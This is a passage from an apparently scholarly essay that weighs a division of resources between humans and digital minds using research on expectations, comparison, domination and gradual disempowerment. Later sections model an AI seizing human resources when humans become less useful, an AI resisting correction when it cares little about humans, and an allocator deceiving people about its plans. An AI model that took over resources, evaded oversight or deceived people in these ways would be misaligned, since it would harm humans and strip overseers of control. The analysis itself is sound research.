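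In most earlier theories, the reference point is whatever the person already had. Kőszegi and Rabin take it to be what the person recently expected. In one of their examples, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, even though the salary is better than having no job. They argue that the experiments behind the older view are consistent with both theories, because the participants expected to keep what they had.

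To apply the model to the numerical case, let m be the natural logarithm, and let gains count once and losses twice.

| Units humans expected | Units they get | Consumption utility | Gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 200 | 5.30 | +0.69 | 5.99 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.30 | −3.22 | 2.08 |
| 100 or 1,000, with even chances | 200 | 5.30 | −1.26 | 4.04 |
| 40 | 200 | 5.30 | +1.61 | 6.91 |
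| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

Humans who expected the announced tenth (1,000 units) and got 200 score less than half as much as humans who stayed at 100 and expected nothing better. When people are unsure what they will get, the model compares the outcome with each possibility and averages the results. Humans who get 200 units after thinking they had more than about a 35% chance of getting 1,000, and would otherwise stay at 100, still score lower than humans who stayed at 100 and expected to.

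This ranking also doesn't depend on counting losses double. Disappointed humans with 200 units score below contented humans with 100 as long as losses count at least 0.43 times as much as consumption utility. But the weights do affect the size of the score, and in this example the size is wrong. The disappointed humans score 2.08, the same as someone who expected 8 units and has 8, a fifth of what a human needs to subsist, yet nobody would give up a disappointing 200 units to starve as expected.

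Kőszegi and Rabin accept that consumption itself can matter more than loss aversion in extreme cases. Someone who expects slightly too little water to survive would be made much happier by an extra quart than they would be made unhappy by a quart less. A logarithm isn't steep enough near starvation to capture this. The totals in the table also more plausibly measure how an outcome feels when it arrives than how well a life goes, because the formula has no term for how long a disappointment lasts.

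### Evidence on expectations

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) used small sums of money to test how expectations affect happiness. In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a certain payment and a gamble, and after every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. On average their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness didn't rise.

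People's happiness ratings depended on the certain payments they chose, the average payoff of the gambles they chose, and the prediction error, which is the difference between what a gamble paid and its average payoff. A model using all three explained about 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. People were happier when a gamble paid more than expected. They were also happier when they expected a good result, even in a later version of the experiment that hid half the outcomes.

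In this model, therefore, an extra pound of expected payoff makes people happier while they wait but makes any given result more disappointing. The second effect was larger, so higher expectations lowered happiness overall once people knew the result.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 smartphone users who played for points. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) repeated the work in a preregistered study, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. FORRT's entry for *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in an atlas of replications lists the original results as "mostly confirmed". However, in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness then depended on how surprising a win was, and the gap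 between the expected and actual amounts made no difference. It is therefore risky to infer from these experiments that missing 800 units hurts more than missing 80.

These experiments also tested very small disappointments. In the scanner study, the prizes were at most £3, and a win five choices earlier had only 8% of the effect of a win that had just happened. By contrast, a household that has planned its future around 100 units and receives 20 has to live with the result for decades.

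Other experiments have cast doubt on the idea that expectations set the reference point. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, people who expect to keep an item should value it more. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, gave people an item and varied how likely they were to keep it, but found little sign of this effect.

The evidence that losses count about twice as much as equal gains comes partly from national economies. De Neve and colleagues (2018), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, combined a poll covering more than 150 countries with surveys of 2.3 million Americans and four decades of European data. Reported well-being was more than twice as sensitive to a shrinking economy as to a growing one. Recessions also bring unemployment and insecurity, so loss aversion may not explain the whole difference. The study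 measures growth against the economy's previous level. By that standard, humans in the numerical case have gained, since their holding has doubled.

### Evidence on comparison

People's well-being might depend on other people's incomes as well as on their own expectations. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) matched interviews with thousands of Americans to average earnings in their local areas, each with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal cut in the person's own income.

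If this held everywhere, growth that raised all incomes equally would make nobody happier. But *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways richer neighbours can affect people: they may pay for better public services, push up the cost of living, give people hope of higher incomes themselves, or make them feel poor by comparison. In American polling data, well-being was higher where nearby incomes were high, but lower where incomes across the wider metropolitan area were high. If digital minds paid for hospitals that treated humans, their wealth could likewise make humans happier, even if some disliked the comparison.

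The effect of comparison is easier to isolate when people learn something new about incomes that haven't changed. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of California's state employees on a searchable website. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) told a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site by email, then surveyed all staff there a few days later. The email raised the proportion who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%.

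Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the proportion who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. It did not make employees above the median more satisfied. Only about 28% of people visited the site because of the email, so the effect on those who looked could be up to 3.6 times as large.

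Low-paid staff became less satisfied after learning what their colleagues earned. Card and colleagues note that the opposite should have happened if staff had taken their colleagues' high pay as a sign that a raise was on the way. The study's main weakness is that only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, which left 6,411 people to analyse. The email put some people off replying, but a second email, about a site that listed only top administrators' pay, put off about as many. Low-paid staff who disliked what they found therefore probably didn't distort the results by replying at a different rate.

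Norway provides evidence from a whole population, because its tax records, which were already public, became easy to search online in 2001. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 and estimates that this change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. These percentages don't show how much the poor lost, because the gaps would also widen if the rich became happier.

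Neighbours' windfalls have had less consistent effects on well-being. Card and colleagues cite a study by Peter Kuhn and others, who found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won the lottery. In rural Kenya, where a charity gave large cash grants to randomly chosen households, Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that increases in neighbours' wealth lowered people's life satisfaction, though the effect faded with time. Egger and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a larger Kenyan programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households. Households that received nothing spent more, because recipients bought things from them, and prices hardly rose. A transfer to one group can therefore make its neighbours less satisfied even while it makes them materially better off.

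People's reactions may also depend less on what others have than on whether they resent it. *Relative Deprivation* (Smith et al., 2012) reviewed 210 studies with about 186,000 participants. It found stronger links between relative deprivation and outcomes such as protest and poor health when researchers measured anger and resentment as well as asking people whether they had less than others. This suggests that how an allocator explains a division could matter almost as much as the division itself.

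Even when people care about others' rewards, they may care much more about their own. In two sets of experiments on social decisions, reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), a participant's own reward accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in momentary happiness, while a partner's reward accounted for 5% and 6%.

### Absolute income and getting used to it

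*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, with no sign of a ceiling, and the difference between rich and poor countries was about as large as one would predict from the difference between rich and poor people within a country. If satisfaction depended mainly on relative income, the difference between countries should have been much smaller.

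Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion about moment-to-moment happiness, using reports from 33,391 employed Americans. For most people, happiness kept rising with income well beyond $100,000 a year. It levelled off at about that point only among the unhappiest fifth or so, perhaps because money does little for troubles such as bereavement or depression.

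These are mostly comparisons between people at different incomes, so they can't rule out that happiness helps people earn more. Lottery studies avoid this problem because luck decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than other players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. Winning had a smaller effect on how happy they felt.

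People often get used to being richer to some extent, but not always. Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch (2010) followed nearly 8,000 people in Germany and found that much of the happiness from a rise in income wore off within four years. They couldn't detect the same adaptation to changes in status, measured by occupational prestige. If humans responded this way, they might get used to having 200 units but still be unhappy that digital minds had taken over the most respected jobs.

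Humans might adapt to the gain of 100 units, which would make the allocation less generous than it looked, or to the disappointment about the other 800, which would make it less harmful. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, they adapt to both. Once humans have received 200 units for long enough to expect it, they no longer feel a gain or loss. Their score is then 5.30, whatever they once hoped for, which is still 0.69 higher than their score at 100.

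### What would count as a loss of well-being

Most of these studies ask people how happy or satisfied they are. Whether the answers measure well-being depends on what well-being is, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory.

On hedonist theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If disappointment at getting 200 units is unpleasant, it lowers well-being for as long as people feel it. Momentary ratings like those of Rutledge and colleagues are therefore the most relevant evidence, and life satisfaction is only a rough guide. On the usual figures, the disappointment would have to be very intense or last very long to outweigh the decades of pleasures that an extra 100 units could buy.

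On desire-based theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Wanting something is different from expecting it. Humans may want a tenth of the economy without ever having thought they would get it, and many people expect an inheritance they would happily do without. How much the 800 units matter therefore depends on how strongly humans want them. The job searches at the University of California may be better evidence of this than the satisfaction ratings, because looking for a new job takes effort. A desire can also remain unsatisfied after the disappointment has worn off, so humans who had cheerfully adapted to 200 units could still lack something they wanted.

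According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. An extra 100 units would probably help humans get most of these goods. A broken expectation would matter mainly through its effects, for example if it left people too depressed to see their friends. Many such theories include pleasure on the list, so the disappointment itself would also count as a loss, but only one among many possible gains.

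The three theories can therefore disagree about whether a change makes people better or worse off. Suppose that humans who expected 1,000 units are miserable for years after receiving 200, while their health and education improve. Even if they accept the same survey results, a hedonist might conclude that the allocation made these people's lives worse, while a defender of an objective list might conclude that it made them better. The gap between 5.99 and 2.08 is a gap in well-being only if the feeling of gain or loss counts toward well-being alongside consumption, with as much weight as the example gives it.

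### Lowering expectations

If a measure of harm includes disappointment, an allocator can reduce measured harm by lowering people's expectations, without giving them anything. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that a person is happier with a given outcome when their reference point is lower. In the table, humans who get 200 units after expecting 40 score 6.91, the same as humans who were promised 1,000 and got them. An allocator could therefore persuade people to expect bare subsistence, give them 200 units instead of 1,000, and report the same well-being.

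It is hard to prevent a sense of loss by lowering the expectations of people who already expect more. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point is what people believed in the recent past, so last-minute corrections don't help. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't receive a long-expected $100 will still experience a loss when the money doesn't come. An earlier warning may only make the pain come sooner. In their later model, from *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2008), utility depends directly on changes in people's beliefs about their present and future consumption, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases.

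Suppose the allocator tells humans a year ahead that they will get 200 units instead of 1,000. Suppose also that news about the future counts as much as news about the present. Humans then lose 3.22 when they hear the warning and nothing more when the units arrive. A series of smaller warnings would add up to the same loss, or to a larger one if people are most sensitive to the first small drop below what they expect. An early warning can still be kinder, because it lets people cancel plans they will no longer have the resources for.

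People who have not yet formed an expectation are easier to manipulate. An allocator could tell each new generation to expect 40 units and then surprise it with 200. But if the allocator gave 200 every year, people would soon come to expect it, and their score would fall from 6.91 to 5.30. To keep producing pleasant surprises, the allocator would have to keep deceiving people about its plans. Knowledge is a good on most objective lists, so a defender of an objective-list theory could say that the deception itself made people's lives worse.

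Low expectations also have a drawback that the 2006 formula leaves out. Rutledge and colleagues found that looking forward to a good result makes people happier before it arrives. A generation that expected to live at subsistence would miss years of this pleasure and might also save too much, have fewer children than it wanted, or never train for careers it could have afforded.

Hiding what others have would work in a similar way. Card and colleagues point out that about a third of American companies forbade employees to discuss their pay, and that employers have a reason to do so if disclosure upsets low-paid staff more than it pleases the rest. An allocator could keep digital minds' holdings secret for the same reason. Secrecy would spare humans the comparison, but it would also make it harder for them to tell whether the allocator had treated them fairly, and it would not lower the price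 of land.

One solution is to compare divisions as if people had correctly expected each of them. Humans then score 6.91 with 1,000 units, 5.30 with 200 and 4.61 with 100, and the allocator gains nothing by lowering their expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin show that when there is no uncertainty, people in their model choose what gives them the most consumption utility, so this method matches how people with accurate expectations would choose for themselves. However, it ignores real disappointment. An auditor could count that separately, measuring it from what humans expected before the allocator began trying to change their minds. This disappointment would be a reason to compensate people or make changes slowly, whether or not they had a legitimate expectation of the units.

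### From colleagues to a 2% share

All of this evidence concerns humans comparing themselves with other humans, usually people who live or work nearby. In the California study, 87% of the people who visited the website because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up people on other campuses. The results may therefore apply to humans comparing themselves with digital minds that do the same jobs, but they provide little evidence about comparisons with other digital minds.

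The 2% share also describes a group, while the studies compare individuals. With 999 digital minds for each human, a human's part of the 200 units is 20 times the average holding. A website like the one in California that listed individual holdings would show humans near the top, unless a few digital minds held most of the wealth. Satisfaction in that study was more closely related to people's rank than to the size of the pay gap, so by that measure most humans would have little reason to be dissatisfied.

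We can see how much this matters by extrapolating Luttmer's result far beyond his data. Suppose well-being depends on the logarithm of the ratio of a person's holding to the average, so that equal percentage rises in one's own holding and everyone else's cancel out. Before digital minds arrive, every human has the average and the score is 0. Afterwards, each human has 20 times the average and the score is ln 20, or about +3.0. With only one digital mind for each human, the average would be 25 times what a human has, and the score would be −3.2. If humans instead compared their total holding with the whole economy, the score would be −3.9 for either number of digital minds.

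These numbers extrapolate from Americans whose local incomes differed by modest amounts to an economy that has grown a hundredfold and is populated mostly by another kind of mind, so they should not be read as forecasts. Comparisons with such distant others might matter less, as comparisons with celebrities seem to, or they might matter more because humans would have no prospect of catching up. The finding that low-paid employees start looking for other jobs also has no obvious equivalent for humans who have only one allocator.

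The evidence on absolute income requires less extrapolation, since a doubling from 100 to 200 units is well within the range that economists have studied. If 200 units buy twice as much as 100 did before, the income surveys and the lottery study both give reason to expect that humans would be more satisfied with their lives in the long run. The evidence on expectations suggests that they would be disappointed at first. Neither the three-pound gambles nor the national surveys can show how long the disappointment would last after an announcement on this scale.

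## Loss of power and exposure to domination

Even humans who were content with 200 units would want to keep them. When they had the whole economy, nobody outside humanity could change the terms on which they lived. With a 2% share they own twice as much, but they may have much less say over what the allocator does next year.

Philosophers call one form of this problem domination. Philip Pettit, who revived the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), held that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even without using it. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him orders, but could start tomorrow with nothing to stop him. Pettit later explained "at will" in terms of control, so taxation need not dominate citizens if they share equally in controlling the government that taxes them.

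Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives three conditions for domination. One party depends on the relationship and would find it hard to leave, the other has more power, and no effective, commonly known rules limit how that power is used. All three would hold if an allocator could cut the humans' 200 units whenever it liked. If digital minds wrote strict rules for the allocator without consulting humans, the rules would reduce domination on Lovett's account, but Pettit would object that humans had no control over them.

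Humans can lose power in several ways when their share shrinks, even if their holdings grow. Suppose each side spends a tenth of its holdings on lobbying. Humans used to spend 10 units with no opposition, and now spend 20 against the digital minds' 980. When humans did all the work, a general strike would have stopped the economy, but it would hardly matter if machines did nearly all of it. If the allocator later broke its promise, humans might need lawyers, computing power or energy that only digital minds could sell them.

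### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative. This second reason is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

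In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People have money mainly because they work, and companies mostly produce what people will buy. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would probably produce what its new recipients wanted instead.

States depend on people too. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to invest in their education, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. AI could also replace soldiers and police.

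The numerical case resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which humans keep a lot of wealth but lose economic influence. They think this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet even basic needs. Redistribution may not prevent relative disempowerment from becoming absolute. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

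The oil states are suggestive evidence, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also keep a great deal of political influence, though most no longer work. Both examples suggest institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and police, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. The argument also depends on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped while AI still needed human workers, humans would keep some of their influence.

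### Protection through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to protect humans by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They begin with a game between humans and AIs that have different goals. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

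Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable solution. Suppose that, with this right, humans who exploit AIs get 3,500 instead of 5,000, and AIs that obey get 1,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000. But if humans could get only 3,999 from exploitation to begin with, no such arrangement would work, because they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make AIs prefer obeying, and would do better by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since treating them better would always leave humans with less.

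Humans and AIs both gain from trade. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. Courts can enforce billions of small contracts between the two sides, though they could not enforce a treaty in which each promised not to destroy the other, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. A side that attacks also gives up all the later gains from trade. AIs that own property have something to lose, so fines can deter them.

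Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea". They limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, because an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans. But they think humans may stay useful for longer than many people expect. Even if AIs were better at every task, their time might be so valuable that they would pay humans to do less important tasks. Salib and Goldstein also consider the worry that AIs would use their wealth to gain power over humans, but expect the rights to do more good than harm.

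Being useful to AIs is not enough to make humans safe. In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI that doesn't care about humans weighs what it would gain by taking their resources against the loss of their work and the damage they could do in a conflict. Suppose humans' holdings have grown from 100 units to 200, their work adds 150 units a year to the economy, and they could inflict losses of 80. The AI would lose 230 units by taking their 200, so it has a reason to keep the peace. If robots then replace half of the human contribution, the AI would lose only 155, and it would gain by taking the 200. Had humans still held only 100 units, a loss of 155 would have been enough to deter it. So humans can become less secure by getting richer, if they don't also become more useful or better able to defend themselves.

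### The risk of losing everything

Humans with less power might complain that they are now more likely to lose what they have, or that they are at somebody's mercy even if no loss ever comes. The risk of loss is easier to measure.

Suppose humans receive 200 units a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that they lose everything for good. After t years, their expected income is 200 × 0.99ᵗ. After 29 years, this falls below 150, the amount they would have had without digital minds. The chance that they lose everything within 70 years is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%.

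| Yearly chance of losing everything | Years until 200 units are worth less than a secure 150 | Chance of loss within 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 288 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 58 | 30% |
| 1% | 29 | 50% |
| 2% | 15 | 76% |

These figures count units of resources. If the units are instead valued on the logarithmic curve, with subsistence at zero, the 200 units at a 1% risk are worth less than a secure 150 after only 20 years. Even this comparison favors the allocator, because it treats losing everything as no worse than living at subsistence.

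The comparison assumes that the 150 units would have been perfectly safe. If wars or disasters would have given humans a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin anyway, the riskier 200 units would stay ahead for 57 years. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the table shows how much the comparison depends on them. If the risk were 0.1% a year, most people would probably accept it in exchange for the extra 50 units.

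This complaint fits the counterfactual account well, at least in advance, because the risk lowers how well off humans can expect to be. It is harder to say whether the risk harmed humans who live through all 70 years without losing anything. They may have worried, saved too much or avoided criticising the allocator, and any of these would have harmed them. But if they never knew about the risk, it is not obvious that it made their lives worse.

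### Exposure without loss

Suppose an allocator could take the 200 units at will but is certain never to do so, whatever humans say or do. The risk is zero and humans have no need to flatter it, but Pettit would still say that it dominates them.

Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that if a mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, nobody can escape it, because a large enough group of other people could always combine to overpower anyone. The police who protect a person from her neighbours could also turn on her. Defenders of Pettit reply that people who could combine, but haven't, do not yet form an agent with power over anybody. That reply is reasonable for a crowd of strangers, but less reassuring for thousands of digital minds copied from one original, since Mohseni notes that such copies may bargain as a single party.

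Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) argues that theories of domination misidentify what people object to. Kolodny holds that people have a claim against being set beneath another individual as an inferior. The slave's complaint is that he stands in this relation to his master, and a remote possibility of interference would not explain that complaint. This seems to describe the kindly master better than Pettit's account does. It would also matter whether the allocator had a mind. Villagers below a dam are exposed to disaster, but they are not the dam's inferiors. If the allocator were a mindless program, humans could object to the risk, or to standing beneath whoever controlled the program. If it were a digital mind, they could object to standing beneath the allocator itself.

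A small share of resources doesn't necessarily create either relation. A retired teacher owns a tiny fraction of her country's wealth, but a billionaire who wants her house can't simply take it. If the law protected the humans' 200 units as well as it protects her house, digital minds wouldn't dominate them merely by owning the other 98%.

### Who enforces the protection

The teacher can rely on the law partly because judges, police officers and voters are people much like her. Many of them own houses too, and a government that let billionaires seize homes would need their cooperation. Humans with 2% of the economy might have the same rights on paper while digital minds ran the courts, the police and the land registry.

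Mohseni considers whether law could protect humans after they lose their bargaining power. Something would have to enforce the law. If another AI enforced it, humans' protection would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If each AI had a built-in constraint that made it obey, the constraint would amount to a way of making the AI care. Either way, humans would need assurance about the enforcer that the text of the law could not give them.

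Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic. They propose a kind of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would own. To the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, they reply that the state could tax them and redistribute the money. Humans would still be able to vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or license companies according to their record. They add that without such companies, the profits of automation might go to the few firms that own the technology.

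They add that companies which benefit from trade would have a reason to stop any AI that broke the law. This is a good reason to expect digital minds to protect one another's property. But many societies have carefully protected some people's property while taking other people's, and digital minds might come to see human property as an exception they could safely make. The rest of the reply assumes that human votes will keep deciding what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Politicians might stay in office but rely on AI to draft laws and explain them.

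Some legal protections are still much better than others. Humans would be less exposed to an allocator that needed an independent court's consent to cut their holdings than to one that could act alone, even if digital minds sat on the court. Lovett's account can allow for this difference, but a theory that counts every conceivable coalition as a dominator cannot.

### People who value control for its own sake

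Mohseni has a separate result about humans who value control, meaning the ability to correct an AI, as well as consumption. Let c be the weight they put on control, between 0 and 1, and let ρ be the probability that they correct the AI for each unit of control they have. Let g be how fully the AI achieves its goal under the agreed division, and α how much it cares about humans, both also between 0 and 1. Suppose that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control, and that the AI has almost all the bargaining power. Humans then end up better off than before AI only if

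α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

Giving humans more control satisfies the AI's care for them, which is worth αc to it. But it also makes them more likely to correct the AI, at a cost to its own goal of (1 − α)ρg. An AI for which the cost is larger gives humans no more control than it has to. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the care required from about 0.17 to 0.5. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about humans, or it will resist. (The exact numbers depend on how we scale the two sides' payoffs.)

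We can apply this to the numerical case with Mohseni's formula for consumption, assuming AI makes resources 100 times as productive. The payoff from consumption rises from 0.63 with the original 100 units to 0.86 with 200. Humans who lose all control in exchange are worse off overall if c is above about 19%. If c is above about 27%, even the whole economy would not compensate them, so the assumption behind the result holds.

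The result does not show that people should value control this much. If someone wants control only as protection against later losses, the complaint about risk already covers the loss of control, and counting it again would exaggerate the harm. But if people care about control for its own sake, desire-based theories of well-being imply that losing it can make their lives go worse, even if the allocator never takes anything.

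### Measuring human power

If humans can lose power while getting richer, an auditor needs to measure more than holdings. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. An auditor could collect these figures fairly easily, but could not tell from them whether humans could reverse AI's decisions.

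In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose measuring a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. They apply an exponent to each probability (they suggest 2), add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. With an exponent of 2, a person who is certain to reach whichever of 16 goals they choose has four bits of power, as does a person with an even chance of reaching whichever of 64 goals they choose.

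Suppose a person with 100 units of resources can attain any of 100 goals with certainty, and with 200 units can attain any of 200. Doubling their resources from 100 to 200 units then gives them one extra bit of power. But if a less secure position cuts their chance of reaching each goal to 70%, they have slightly less power than when they started, because 200 × 0.7² is 98, less than the original 100.

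Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores with a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power. When its inequality parameter is 1, two people with four bits each have a combined score of 3, while one person with two bits and another with six have about 1.9. An AI that used this measure would have a reason not to empower a small human elite at everyone else's expense. The proposal is still theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper.

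The measure accounts for the complaint about risk but not the complaint about exposure. It is based on each person's chances given what the AI is expected to do, so a benevolent AI's power to take everything doesn't affect the score if the AI certainly won't use it. An auditor could calculate the score again, assuming the AI does its worst. The gap between the two scores would roughly indicate how much humans depend on the AI's goodwill.

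### Human control over digital minds

The objection to being at another's mercy may also apply to digital minds under human control. Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law AIs are the property of the companies that make them, which may switch them off or reprogram them. If digital minds have interests that count morally and can make choices of their own, this looks like domination on any of the accounts above. A digital mind could not leave, its owner would have far more power, and hardly any rules would limit how the owner used that power. This would hold even if the owner were kind, as in the case of the kindly master.

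Salib and Goldstein's proposal would reduce this power, though they defend it as a way to keep humans safe and do not assume that AIs have any moral standing. If an AI had only a right not to be deleted, its owner could still take up all of its time. Rights to contract and own property would let it pursue some goals of its own, and Salib and Goldstein think these rights would also be better for AIs that turned out to have well-being.

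There may be good reasons to keep some control anyway. Nobody can yet reliably ensure that an AI has the goals its designers intended, and a dangerous mistake could be impossible to undo. A quarantine also restricts people who have done nothing wrong, but it is easier to justify if it is temporary, follows public rules and allows appeals. Similar limits would make human control over digital minds less dominating on Lovett's account, but Pettit would also require that digital minds have some influence over the rules.

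Control is hard to share through voting. With 999 digital minds for each human, one vote each would give humans 0.1% of the votes, less than their share of resources. A human veto over every decision would let a thousandth of the population block anything the rest wanted. The two groups could instead agree that any change to either group's basic rights or holdings needs a majority in both. Neither group could then change these alone, but an unfair division would also be harder to correct. Enforcing the rule would require courts and police that neither group controlled by itself, and those would be difficult to maintain if digital minds did nearly all the work.
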